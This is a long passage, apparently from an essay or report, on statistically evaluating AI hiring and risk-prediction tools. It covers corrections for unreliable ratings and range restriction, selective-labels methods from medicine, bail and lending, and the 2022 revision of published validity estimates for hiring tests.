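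Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* (2000) that Murphy and DeShon's reasoning confuses reliability, which is how consistent a measure is, with validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. They argued that the same reasoning would rule out the usual measurement models for job ratings and for most other measures in psychology, leaving researchers unable to do meaningful work.

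*Progress in psychometrics* (2000), Murphy and DeShon's rejoinder, calls for generalizability theory instead. This method divides the variation in ratings among its sources, such as employees, supervisors and items, and the researcher decides which sources count as error for a particular purpose. Murphy and DeShon consider it more realistic than treating two supervisors as interchangeable versions of the same test.

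The best argument for correcting is that uncorrected results can hide a real relationship or suggest a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose two companies use the same AI, and its validity against true scores is .30 in both. If the ratings have a reliability of .45 in one company and .80 in the other, the observed correlations will be about .20 and .27. A reader could conclude that the AI works better in the second company, when the only difference is that the ratings there are more reliable. Viswesvaran, Ones and colleagues (2014) argue in *Measurement Error Obfuscates Scientific Knowledge* that research findings cannot build on one another unless researchers correct for unreliability. Schmidt reported in 2010 that 90% of the meta-analyses in *Psychological Bulletin* from 1978 to 2006 made no correction for measurement error.

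Both sides have a point, because the right treatment depends on what the employer wants to predict. An employer that moves recruits between teams needs people most supervisors would rate highly, so one supervisor's particular view is mostly noise. If each recruit will stay in one role under one supervisor, part of that supervisor's view may reflect real performance in that role. Counting that part as performance rather than noise lowers the AI's corrected validity, because the AI should then have predicted it and didn't.

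*Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* gives an idea of how much ratings can depend on the rater. At a British manufacturer, 244 supervisors rated 392 managers. Depending on how the researchers combined the scores, 17% to 22% of the variation came from some supervisors being generally harsher than others, and another 26% to 34% came from particular supervisors' views of particular managers.

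To estimate how much of this variation might be real, the researchers borrowed a figure from assessment centres, where trained observers score candidates on several simulated work tasks. In two earlier studies, between 34% and 38% of the variation in such scores came from candidates doing better on some tasks than others. Treating the same share of rater variation as real raised the reliability of the manufacturer's ratings from .50 to as much as .69. For the invented employer, a reliability of .69 would lower the AI's corrected validity from .28 to .24.

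The borrowed share may be too high, because assessment centres choose tasks that differ from one another and ordinary work may vary less. The researchers also applied the share to all systematic variation between supervisors, including general harshness, which is not evidence of how well a particular employee works.

Some evidence suggests that supervisors disagree partly because they see different work. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance* cites a provisional reliability estimate of about .80 in fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters typically watch the same person at the same time. This is well above the .65 for pairs of direct supervisors, but the comparison is indirect, and the tasks in those fields may also be easier to score.

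A study to settle the question would have several supervisors all observe and rate the same employees in each of several settings. If supervisors agreed closely about each setting but an employee's ratings changed from one setting to another, much of the ordinary disagreement would reflect real differences in performance. If they disagreed even about the same work, Schmidt and his colleagues would have the better case for treating disagreement as error. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance* proposes a similar design and adds training for some raters, which would test whether different standards cause part of the disagreement.

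An employer could run a less expensive check by testing whether an opinion that only one supervisor holds predicts anything outside the ratings. For example, if one supervisor thinks more highly of someone's client work than the other does, clients should complain about that person less often the following year than the other supervisor's rating would suggest.

### When an AI has learned a supervisor's tastes

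Even if psychologists settled that dispute, an AI trained on ratings could still violate the correction's main assumption. Suppose a vendor trained the employer's AI on years of ratings by one manager, who favours former athletes, and the same manager now rates the 200 recruits. Applications often mention sport, so the AI can score former athletes higher too, without being any better at finding good workers.

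Say that 60% of the variation in the manager's ratings reflects how well recruits work, 16% reflects the soft spot and 24% is random. Athletes work no better or worse than anyone else, and the AI's scores correlate .10 with the quality of recruits' work and .30 with the manager's soft spot. The observed correlation is then:

(.10 × √.60) + (.30 × √.16) = .08 + .12 = .20

Ratings from another supervisor with no special liking for athletes would correlate .60 with the manager's, so the analyst would correct the observed validity of .20 to .26. The true validity is .10. The uncorrected figure is already twice as high as it should be, and the correction makes the overstatement worse because it enlarges the part that came from the shared taste.

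A general formula shows how the problem grows as ratings become less reliable:

corrected validity = true validity + (correlation between the AI's scores and the rating errors) × √((1 − reliability) ÷ reliability)

In the example, the AI's scores correlate .19 with all the rating errors together. The correction overstates validity by this correlation times the square root of (1 − reliability)/reliability. At a reliability of .60, the square root is .82, so the overstatement is about .16. At a reliability of .45, the square root would be 1.11, and the same correlation would overstate validity by .21. If supervisors can see the AI's scores when they rate recruits, their errors can also become correlated with those scores, even when the AI has never learned from their ratings.

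These percentages are invented, but at the British manufacturer, particular supervisors' views of particular people accounted for at least a quarter of the variation. An AI could learn only the preferences that leave some trace in an application. A model trained on many supervisors' ratings should also be less likely to learn any one supervisor's preferences.

The employer can test for the problem by asking someone whose ratings were not in the training data to rate the same recruits. In the example, a second supervisor who is just as reliable but doesn't favour athletes would give ratings that correlate about .08 with the AI's scores. Dividing that by √.60 gives the correct .10. With 200 recruits, a gap between .20 and .08 would be barely distinguishable from chance, so a smaller gap would not rule out that the AI had learned the manager's tastes.

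If every supervisor in the company likes former athletes, the second supervisor's ratings will contain the same error. The two supervisors will also agree more closely, which will make their ratings look like a more reliable measure of work than they are. The employer would then need an outcome that doesn't depend on the company's supervisors, such as a work test scored by outsiders who know neither the recruits' backgrounds nor the AI's scores.

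## Allowing for cases whose outcomes were never observed

Correcting for unreliable ratings raised the hypothetical AI's correlation from .20 to .26, but that figure describes only the 200 people the employer hired. The employer wants to know how well the scores would sort all 1,000 applicants, 800 of whom have no ratings. Personnel psychologists usually use a formula that extrapolates from the recruits to the other applicants. This is sometimes reasonable. When it isn't, an evaluator has to find evidence about the rejected cases or work out how much their missing outcomes could change the result.

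### How selection narrows the scores

If the employer had hired only people who scored between 78 and 82, the scores would do little to predict which recruits would do best, even if they separated good applicants from bad ones well. The recruits' scores would hardly vary, while their effort and luck would vary as much as ever. Psychologists call this narrowing of scores "range restriction". If a score correlates .50 with performance among all applicants and the employer hires the top half by score, the correlation among the recruits is only .33.

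The U ratio measures the narrowing by dividing the standard deviation of applicants' scores by that of recruits' scores. For this employer it is 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, use the inverse, which would be 0.80 here, so an analyst who borrows a published ratio should check which version it is.

The most widely used correction is Case II, one of three that the psychologist Robert Thorndike set out in 1949:

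corrected validity = U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among recruits after the correction for unreliable ratings. With r = .26 and U = 1.25, the result is .32.

A correlation of .26 means that the scores account for about 6.7 of every 100 units of variance in recruits' performance, and other things account for the remaining 93.3. The variance of the scores is 1.25², or 1.56, times as large among applicants as among recruits. If performance rises with the score at the same rate in both groups, the scores account for 10.4 units among applicants, while the other 93.3 units stay the same. The scores then account for 10.4 of 103.7 units, or about 10%, so the correlation among applicants is the square root of .10, or about .32.

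Le and Schmidt's statistical conditions are that performance follows a straight line as scores rise, with equal scatter around the line at every score. Among applicants with equal scores, the employer's other grounds for hiring must also have carried no further information about performance. If recruiters could pick the more promising of two applicants with the same score, the recruits' performance is a poor guide to how the rejected applicants would have performed. Lopsided scores can also distort the adjustment, as *Skew and kurtosis distort range restriction adjustments* discusses. An AI that scores most applicants between 85 and 95 and a few below 40 would need checking for this.

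The fully corrected validity is .30 if the ratings' reliability is .65, and .36 if it is .45. Sampling error still matters more than this difference in reliability, since the 95% confidence interval is about .10 to .51.

### Why the hiring rate is a poor substitute for U

Employers that discard rejected applicants' scores can't calculate U, and estimating it from the hiring rate can mislead. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer hires exactly the top 20%, the standard deviation among recruits is 47% of that among applicants, so U is 2.14. With that U, the AI's .26 would become .50 instead of .32.

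This shortcut is right only if employers hired on the score alone and everyone offered the job accepted it. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, say that employers virtually never hire on one score alone. They cite data from 174 American colleges and universities, which offered places to 62% of applicants on average. If the colleges had chosen entirely by scores on the SAT, a standard admission test, that rate would imply a U of 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2.

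### When the score was not the basis for hiring

Case II was designed for direct selection, in which the employer chooses people by the score itself. Two other corrections deal with indirect selection, in which the employer chooses on other grounds related to the score.

| Correction | How the employer chose people | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Case II | By the score, or partly by the score and partly on grounds that add nothing about performance | The score's correlation with performance among recruits; its standard deviation among applicants and recruits |
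| Case III | By another measure that it recorded | Correlations among score, measure and performance for recruits; the measure's standard deviation in both groups |
| Case IV | On grounds that nobody recorded, without using the score | Everything Case II needs, plus the reliability of the score |

All three also need the reliability of the outcome if the analyst wants operational validity.

Suppose the employer's recruiters gave every applicant an overall mark, based partly on the AI's score and partly on an interview, and the employer hired the top 200 by that mark. The employer can then use Case III. Let *b* be the correlation between score and mark among recruits, *c* the correlation between mark and performance among recruits, and V the U ratio of the marks:

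corrected validity = (r + *bc*(V² − 1)) ÷ √((1 + *b*²(V² − 1)) × (1 + *c*²(V² − 1)))

V is 2.14, because the mark alone decided who got in. For the AI's scores to have a standard deviation of 8 among recruits, they must correlate about .68 with the marks among applicants and .40 among recruits. The answer then depends on *c*, which the analyst should also correct for unreliable ratings. The AI's validity is .21 if *c* is zero, .31 if *c* is .10 (almost the same as under Case II), and .41 if *c* is .20. It is highest in the last case because recruiters let in low scorers mainly when they saw something good in them, and those people made the scores look less useful than they are. The .32 could therefore be well off in either direction, and an employer that kept its recruiters' marks can check whether it is.

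Few employers could do this. Le and Schmidt point out that selection usually rests on things nobody has put into numbers, such as recommendation letters and personal impressions. Case IV, which John Hunter and Frank Schmidt proposed in 2004, is for these situations. Its logic is that if an employer hires without seeing a score, its choices narrow the real differences between people that the score measures but leave the score's random error alone. The calculation has four steps:

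1. Use the reliability of the scores to convert their U ratio into a larger one for the underlying quality.
2. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability and by the square root of the scores' reliability among recruits.
3. Apply the Case II formula to the result, using the larger U ratio.
4. Multiply by the square root of the scores' reliability among applicants, because the employer has to use the scores with their errors.

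If the employer had hired without seeing the AI's scores, and those scores had a reliability of .90 among applicants, the U ratio would rise from 1.25 to 1.29 and the corrected validity would be .34.

Case IV still assumes that the other grounds for hiring are related to performance only through what the score measures. In Le and Schmidt's simulations, it remained more accurate than Case II even when this assumption was false. *Revisiting Case IV* replies that the assumption is untestable and may be difficult to meet, and that earlier simulations missed the full extent of the bias. The assumption is hard to believe when an AI reads only application forms and the recruiters also meet the applicants.

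### How much narrowing to expect

Indirect selection usually narrows the spread of scores much less than direct selection does. Sackett and colleagues calculate that selecting half of applicants directly on a score cuts the score's standard deviation to .60 of its original value. Selecting on a different measure that correlates .50 or less with the score leaves .90 or more of the standard deviation, unless the employer hires a tenth of applicants or fewer. The highest correlations they could find between different selection methods were around .50. Random error in the score reduces the narrowing further.

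These figures matter most for concurrent studies, in which researchers test people who already have the job. The employer can't have used the test to hire those people, because they had not yet taken it. In their later article, Sackett and colleagues recommend what they call the principle of conservative estimation, which is to make no correction without a sound basis for estimating the narrowing. Applying that principle to older research started an argument among hiring researchers.

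*Indirect Selection* gives a formula that extends the calculation to any correlation between the score and the basis for hiring. The last column of the table applies Case II to the AI's .26, again on the assumption that the basis for hiring carried no further information about performance.

| Correlation of score with basis for hiring | Standard deviation left, half hired | Standard deviation left, one in five hired | The AI's .26 becomes, one in five hired |
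|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .97 | .96 | .27 |
| .50 | .92 | .90 | .29 |
| .70 | .83 | .79 | .32 |
| .90 | .70 | .61 | .40 |
| 1.00 | .60 | .47 | .50 |

An AI trained on past hires may belong near the bottom of the table. Sackett and colleagues make an exception for new tools that are close variants of the old ones, and they expect such tools to become more common. If a vendor trains an AI to reproduce recruiters' choices, the AI's scores could easily correlate .90 with the criteria used to hire current staff. An uncorrected concurrent study would then report .26 when the better estimate was .40.

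The employer can calculate U directly, though, if it has kept its old applications. It can run the AI on everyone who applied when its current staff did. This wouldn't work with a test, which old applicants can't go back and take, but the AI needs only their applications. The employer should leave out any applications the vendor used in training, since the AI may treat those differently.

Selection can also lower a correlation noticeably when the U ratio is close to 1. Suppose a score, the basis for hiring and performance all correlate .50 with one another among applicants, and the employer hires the top half on that basis. Among those hired, the scores keep 92% of their standard deviation, but their correlation with performance drops from .50 to .41. Case II raises it only to .44, because the formula doesn't correct for the part of the relationship between the basis for hiring and performance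 that is independent of the score.

### When the decision-maker knew more than the record

In that last example, the formula falls somewhat short. If earlier decision-makers acted on important information that the record lacks, a predictor can even look good on the observed cases while ranking the unobserved ones backwards.

This can be seen in testing for heart attacks. Imagine 1,000 emergency patients with normal electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and 1,000 with abnormal ones. In each group, 100 patients have a form of heart disease that doesn't show on an ECG. Another 200 patients in the abnormal group have a form that does show. Doctors choose 800 of the patients with abnormal ECGs more or less at random and test them, and 240 of those, or 30%, have the disease.

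Doctors rarely test patients with normal ECGs unless symptoms or blood results worry them. Among patients with normal ECGs, they test 90 of the 100 who have the hidden disease and 45 of the 900 who are healthy, so 67% of those tested are ill. An AI that learns only from the tested patients' ECGs will conclude that patients with normal ECGs are more likely to be ill than patients with abnormal ones. Among the patients nobody tested, 30% of those with abnormal ECGs have the disease, compared with about 1% of those with normal ones, so the AI will rank these patients in the wrong order.

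Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this pattern in real patients. They trained three AI models to predict who would need a stent or bypass, using ECGs from emergency patients who went on to have cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Among catheterised patients, the models had AUROCs of .740 to .770. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who needed a stent or bypass above one who didn't, so .50 is no better than a coin toss.

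For patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the researchers had to use a different outcome, major cardiac events within 30 days. The models scored .381 to .478 on these patients, which means they tended to rank those who would have an event as safer than those who wouldn't. These scores are hard to compare directly with the others, because some cardiac events have nothing to do with a missed diagnosis. But the change of outcome probably doesn't fully explain the low scores. Models trained on 3 types of heart attack in another hospital's data scored .680 to .709 on the same untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored .310.

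In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues made 70% of cases undetectable from the model's input and gradually shifted from random testing to testing based on doctors' other information. The model's ranking of untested patients fell below chance a little over halfway through this shift and ended at an AUROC of .38. Reweighting the tested patients to resemble everyone else, using only the model's input, didn't prevent the drop below chance. Adding the doctors' information to the weights did prevent it, but an evaluator who had that information would not have the problem.

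Something similar could happen to the employer. If recruiters hire low scorers only after an outstanding interview, the low scorers they hire will do well, and the AI's scores will look useless or even misleading. Recording more of the recruiters' reasons would help, and would take only their time.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Even when nobody recorded the reasons for decisions, an evaluator can learn something from differences in how often decision-makers reject people. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method called contraction that uses these differences. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. Out of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of those released commit a crime before trial. A stricter judge releases 70, and 12 of those released do.

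1. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known.
2. The algorithm ranks them by risk, and the evaluator removes the 20 it rates riskiest. That leaves 70, the number the stricter judge released.
3. The evaluator counts the crimes among those 70. If 10 of the 20 removed defendants committed one, 8 remain.
4. Since the lot gave both judges similar defendants, the evaluator can compare the algorithm's 8 crimes with the stricter judge's 12.

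The method doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done. However, it can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge, and it gives no information about the 10 people that judge jailed. If the judge jailed them for good reasons that weren't recorded in the file, the algorithm also gets credit for the judge's insight.

Differences in skill between judges are a further problem. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example of judges who each decide whether 1,000 people were negligent. One finds 590 liable, of whom 20 had been careful. Another finds 510 liable, of whom 180 had been careful. The second judge looks more lenient but finds many more careful people liable. An evaluator who assumes the judges differ only in strictness could be misled.

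Kleinberg and colleagues also relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges in their study of bail. Using a simulation, they estimated that following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by 42.0% with no more crime. Violent crime and the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed also fell in the simulation. The true effects could be considerably smaller and still be large, but these estimates come from a simulation rather than a trial in which judges used the algorithm.

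Contraction exposes nobody to extra risk, but it needs a large number of cases, assigned to decision-makers at random. If the invented employer had divided its 1,000 applicants at random among five recruiters, the most generous might have hired 60 and the strictest 25. The evaluator would then compare two groups of 25, and in groups that small, success rates of 80% and 60% could easily differ by chance. The method also raises an ethical problem because it depends on similar people being treated differently. An organisation that has measured this inconsistency has good reason to reduce it, which would leave less variation for the next evaluation to use.

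### Putting limits on the missing outcomes

Without several decision-makers to compare, an evaluator can ask how well the AI would perform under every possible set of missing outcomes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains this with loans. If a human officer approved a loan that the AI would refuse, the lender knows whether the borrower repaid. The outcome is unknown when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved.

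Suppose 140 of the employer's 200 recruits, or 70%, turn out to be satisfactory. Of the 200 applicants with the highest AI scores, the employer hired 110, and 88 of those are satisfactory. The other 90 never worked there, so the success rate from hiring the AI's top 200 could be anywhere from 44%, if all 90 would have failed, to 89%, if all would have succeeded. The recruiters' 70% lies within that range, so the records alone can't show whether the AI would have chosen better than they did.

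To narrow the range, the evaluator has to assume something about the 90. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded facts. Among the 110 people whom both the AI and the recruiters would choose, the odds of success are 4 to 1 (88 successes and 22 failures). If the 90 are similar on paper and their odds could be up to twice as high or half as high, between 60 and 80 of them would have succeeded. The AI's success rate would then be between 74% and 84%, so even the lowest estimate is above the recruiters' 70%. The AI's lead is no longer certain only if the odds for the 90 could be as low as about a third of those for the 110.

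The employer can then debate a specific question, which is whether these 90 people, whom recruiters interviewed and turned down, are likely to have less than a third of the odds of success of similar people who got the job. The limit on that difference has to come from outside the data, because more records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

A trial can narrow the range without letting the AI decide anything. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) analyses trials that randomly assign cases to a human with AI advice or a human without it. Suppose each group contains 1,000 loan applicants and officers approve 600. Without AI advice 90 borrowers default, and with it 70 do. Random assignment means that both groups contain about the same number of people who would default if approved, so the officers with advice must have rejected about 20 more of them.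 Since both groups of officers rejected 400 applicants, those with advice must also have rejected about 20 fewer people who would have repaid. The evaluator can work this out without knowing which rejected applicants would have defaulted. The calculation assumes that AI advice affects a loan's outcome only through the officer's decision to approve or reject it.

Such a trial still gives only a range for an AI acting alone. The two groups of officers approve different people, so their combined outcomes narrow the range more than either group's outcomes would alone. D'Amour notes that this range is also narrower than the one given by a comparison with only the most lenient decision-maker.

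Missing outcomes also complicate fairness checks. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether an organisation could replace its algorithm with one that is more accurate for two groups and no less fair. This matters in American employment law, where a selection method that disadvantages one group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. For one common way of measuring accuracy and fairness, they show that an evaluator can sometimes establish that a better algorithm exists whatever the missing outcomes are, and they construct that algorithm. If selection depended only on recorded facts, and every type of case had some chance of being selected, the evaluator can estimate the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The October 2026 draft is preliminary and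 has no applications to real data yet.

Calculating limits costs almost nothing and puts no one at risk. An honest range is often too wide to use. A generous assumption would narrow it, so the employer should decide in advance how generous its assumptions can be, just as it should set its standard for failure in advance.

### Letting a random few through

The most direct remedy is to accept some people the normal process would reject. The employer could hire 30 of the 90 disputed applicants at random. If 21 of the 30 did well, the estimated success rate for all 90 would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 83%. The AI's success rate would then lie between about 67% and 81%, instead of 44% and 89%. This works only if the selection is random, since recruiters would pick the applicants they liked. The new recruits' supervisors shouldn't know how the recruits were selected.

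Admitting people whose outcomes could most affect the answer is much more efficient than admitting people at random from the whole pool of 800. Mansouri tested this on loans whose repayment was known, by hiding some outcomes and then revealing a few. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of the ambiguity about large prediction errors. Choosing them by how much each type of case could affect the answer removed 61%.

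Random admission also protects an AI that its developers retrain on its own results. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that a model retrained only on people above a fixed cut-off can end up as far from the right model as its design permits. In their example, everyone would succeed, but the model accepts only one type of person, a tenth of the population. Every acceptance turns out well, so retraining strengthens the preference, and the training data never include evidence that the other nine-tenths would have succeeded too. Valdrighi and colleagues propose that developers who can't admit people at random train the model against the worst plausible outcomes for rejected cases. In a simulated lending market, this performed almost as well as training with every outcome known.

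If the number of jobs is fixed, each random recruit takes the place of someone the employer preferred, and some of these recruits will do the job badly. Many employers could accept that for a clerical job with a probation period, and the 30 people get a chance they would otherwise have missed. An airline can't try out pilots it believes are unsafe, and a court can't release people it believes are dangerous just to see what they do. Organisations can instead admit people at random near the cut-off, where the decision could reasonably go either way, but then they learn little about the cases far below it.

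In medicine, the randomly selected people would be given a test rather than a job, and the test may be harmful. Doctors can't justify catheterising randomly chosen patients who look healthy. Schubert and colleagues avoided this problem by using an outcome that existed whether or not anyone had ordered the test, which is a good option wherever later records cover everyone. A child welfare agency could visit a random sample of the families its hotline workers had screened out. That wouldn't reduce any child's protection, but it would put some families through an investigation they had done nothing to warrant.

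### Asking experts what would have happened

Sometimes an experiment is impossible and no later record can reveal the missing outcome. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain unconscious on life support, and families and doctors may decide to end treatment because recovery seems very unlikely. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients at one medical centre. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued care, because treatment had been limited or they had another fatal condition. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive.

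The researchers then compared AI models on both sets of patients. On those with known outcomes, a model trained only on known outcomes had an AUROC of .882, and one trained to follow the experts closely had .884, so an evaluator with only those figures would think the models interchangeable. For the patients with hidden outcomes, the first model gave much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. Its estimates differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the second model.

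The model that closely followed the experts predicted less accurately for patients with known outcomes. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and result, where lower is better) was .407, against .116 for the other model. Giving every patient a 50% chance of recovery would score .25. The model that followed the experts had become so pessimistic that it gave low chances to many patients who did recover.

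The experts' estimates are also opinions, as Shen and colleagues stress, and may reflect the same pessimism that led doctors to end treatment. If so, a model that matches the estimates will look accurate and help to repeat the same decisions. Collecting the estimates took at least 4,287 separate reviews by specialists.

Reviews of job applications would be much cheaper. The employer could mix the files of the 90 disputed applicants with those of recruits whose results it already knows, then give them all to managers who took no part in the hiring and don't know the AI's scores. If the managers can't tell which recruits did well, there is little reason to trust their estimates of how the 90 applicants would have done.

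## How corrections changed the findings on hiring tests

The hypothetical employer's AI has a fully corrected validity of .32. To judge whether that is good, the employer would probably compare it with published averages for interviews and tests. Those averages depend on the same two corrections, and Sackett and colleagues reported in 2022 that researchers had misapplied the one for range restriction for decades.

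### How a meta-analysis fills in missing data

A single validity study is usually too small to show much, so researchers combine many in a meta-analysis. They average the observed correlations, giving larger samples more weight, and estimate how much the results vary between studies beyond what chance would cause.

Ideally, researchers would correct each study with its own figures, but few studies report both the reliability of the ratings and the spread of applicants' scores. Researchers therefore average the reliabilities and the U ratios from whichever studies report each, and use the two averages to correct the average correlation from all the studies. In a European meta-analysis of mental ability tests that Sackett and colleagues examined, the researchers had U ratios for only 20 of the 120 studies. The average U ratio was 1.61, and the two corrections raised the tests' estimated validity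 from .29 to .62.

This method is sound if the studies that report a figure are like the ones that don't, but for range restriction there is good reason to think they differ.

### The 1998 and 2022 estimates

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised the evidence on 19 selection methods and reported only fully corrected averages. Their article became the standard reference, with more than 6,500 citations by early 2023. Sackett and colleagues went back to the underlying meta-analyses, added newer ones and removed the corrections for range restriction that they considered unsound.

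| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings (2022) | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews (same planned questions for everyone) | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 | Less correction for restriction; newer studies |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 | A different meta-analysis, without its restriction correction |
| Background questionnaires scored from past employees' results | .35 | .38 | .26 to .50 | Newer studies |
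| Work samples (doing part of the job) | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 | A newer meta-analysis |
| Mental ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 | Mostly the removal of the restriction correction |
| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 | .05 to .57 | A newer meta-analysis with much lower results |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .39 | Mostly the removal of the restriction correction |

The estimated validity of work samples fell the most, but the dispute over range restriction explains little of that drop. The 1998 figure came from a review written before meta-analysis existed, and the newer meta-analysis never corrected for range restriction.

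Sackett and colleagues report that some practitioners were relieved by the new figures. Their own studies had never produced validities as high as the published ones, and they had wondered what they were doing wrong.

### Restriction borrowed from the wrong studies

Only studies that scored applicants can report a U ratio. These are predictive studies, which wait to see how the recruits perform. In many of them, the employer used the scores to decide whom to hire, which greatly narrows the range of scores among those hired. Concurrent studies, which test existing staff, usually involve much less narrowing.

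Sackett and colleagues found that about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses were concurrent. The share ranged from 74% in a meta-analysis of interviews to 98% in one of work samples. Researchers had routinely taken the U ratio from the minority of studies that were predictive and applied it to all the studies.

A made-up example that leaves out rating errors shows how much this can matter. Suppose a test correlates .30 with performance among applicants. In 20 predictive studies, employers hired partly on the test, which narrowed the range of scores (a U ratio of 1.5) and lowered the observed correlation to .21. In 80 concurrent studies, the range has not narrowed, so the correlation is .30. The average of all 100 studies is .28. Correcting that average with a U ratio of 1.5 gives .40, which is .10 too high, while the uncorrected average is only .02 too low.

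But if the range of scores in the 80 concurrent studies had narrowed as much as in the other 20, all 100 studies would show .21. The same correction would then correctly give .30, and the uncorrected estimate would be .09 too low. Most of the argument since 2022 has been about which case is closer to the truth.

Some corrections rested on even less evidence. A 2014 meta-analysis of interviews had no information about how employees in its concurrent studies were hired. Its researchers assumed that every employer had first rejected half the applicants with an ability-based test, then interviewed the rest and hired the top tenth of them. Under that assumption, the validity of structured interviews was estimated at .70. Sackett and colleagues point out that the range restriction in the meta-analysis's predictive studies implied that employers hired about half of applicants, not the one in twenty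 assumed for the concurrent studies.

### Where the .51 for mental ability came from

The best-known figure in the 1998 summary, a validity of .51, has a different weakness. It came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests that the US Employment Service studied in hundreds of workplaces. In jobs of medium complexity, the average observed validity was .28. Correcting for a rating reliability of .60 raised it to .36, and correcting for range restriction with a U ratio of 1.5 raised it to .51.

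Hunter had no applicant scores from which to calculate that ratio, so he pooled the scores of workers in all the jobs studied and used their spread as the spread among applicants for each job. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences objected that the pooled scores describe the national workforce, which is more varied than the people who apply for one kind of job. The employers had also hired these workers without seeing their GATB scores. According to Sackett and colleagues, a U ratio of 1.5 would therefore require employers to have hired on something that correlated at least .80 with the GATB, which they find implausible.

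When Sackett and colleagues repeated Hunter's method on a newer set of GATB studies and allowed for applicants being less varied than the workforce as a whole, the estimated spread among applicants was only 6% larger than among workers in a given job. They also cite Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis of the older studies, which implies a difference of about 16% after the same allowance. With these figures, the Case II formula raises .36 to .38 or .41, well short of .51.

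Removing the correction for range restriction accounts for .15 of the drop from .51 to .31. The other .05 comes from including jobs of every complexity, the newer GATB studies and European data. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects to ignoring job complexity. Sackett and colleagues reply that the averages for other methods cover all kinds of jobs, so for a fair comparison the average for cognitive ability must too. That is reasonable for ranking methods, but an employer hiring engineers should look for results from similarly demanding jobs.

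### Mental ability tests in this century

Most of the data behind both estimates are decades old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average observed validity was .16, which rose to .22 after the researchers corrected for unreliable ratings and, in the predictive studies only, for range restriction.

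The dispute over range restriction can't explain most of the gap between .22 and .51. With a rating reliability of .60, even a U ratio of 1.5 in every study would raise .16 only to about .30. Reaching .51 would require a ratio of about 2.8, roughly the ratio if every employer had hired only the top 5% of applicants on that test.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, suspected that an early version of this analysis drew too heavily on studies designed to show that some new method added value beyond mental ability. Sackett, one of the analysis's authors, and his colleagues replied that they had since added more studies and found no difference in validity between studies that showed such added value and those that didn't or didn't test for it.

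The critics also ask how mental ability could matter less when jobs are becoming more mentally demanding. Sackett and colleagues suggest that teamwork now makes up more of what supervisors rate, so ability predicts a smaller part of a broader outcome. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. If it is right, part of the decline comes from a change in what the ratings measure, and the tests may predict technical work as well as before.

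### What the two sides disagree about as fact

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) set out conditions in which range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) accuse Sackett and colleagues of "dichotomous thinking" for treating all concurrent studies as unrestricted. They point out that restriction differs by type of test. The standard deviation of current employees' scores is typically about 90% or more of the unrestricted value on personality measures, but only about 70 to 80% on mental ability tests. They also argue that employers in predictive studies rarely hire on one score alone, so those studies may not be much more restricted than concurrent ones.

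Ones and Viswesvaran point out that mental ability tests have had similar observed validities in predictive and concurrent studies, which suggests that range restriction affects both kinds of study to a similar degree. They add that employers sometimes run concurrent studies of tests they already use for hiring.

Sackett and colleagues answer that much of this evidence compares the wrong groups. In the GATB data, for example, no employer had used the scores, whether the study was predictive or concurrent. A 1984 meta-analysis that both sides cite did separate the studies by how employers had used the test. The average observed validity of mental ability tests was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the scores, and .26 in predictive studies where the employer used them to hire.

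That pattern supports Sackett and colleagues, though not conclusively. Restriction could explain the lower figure where employers used the scores. It is a less obvious explanation for the gap between .34 and .30, because employers hadn't used the scores in either group. The studies therefore probably differed in other ways too.

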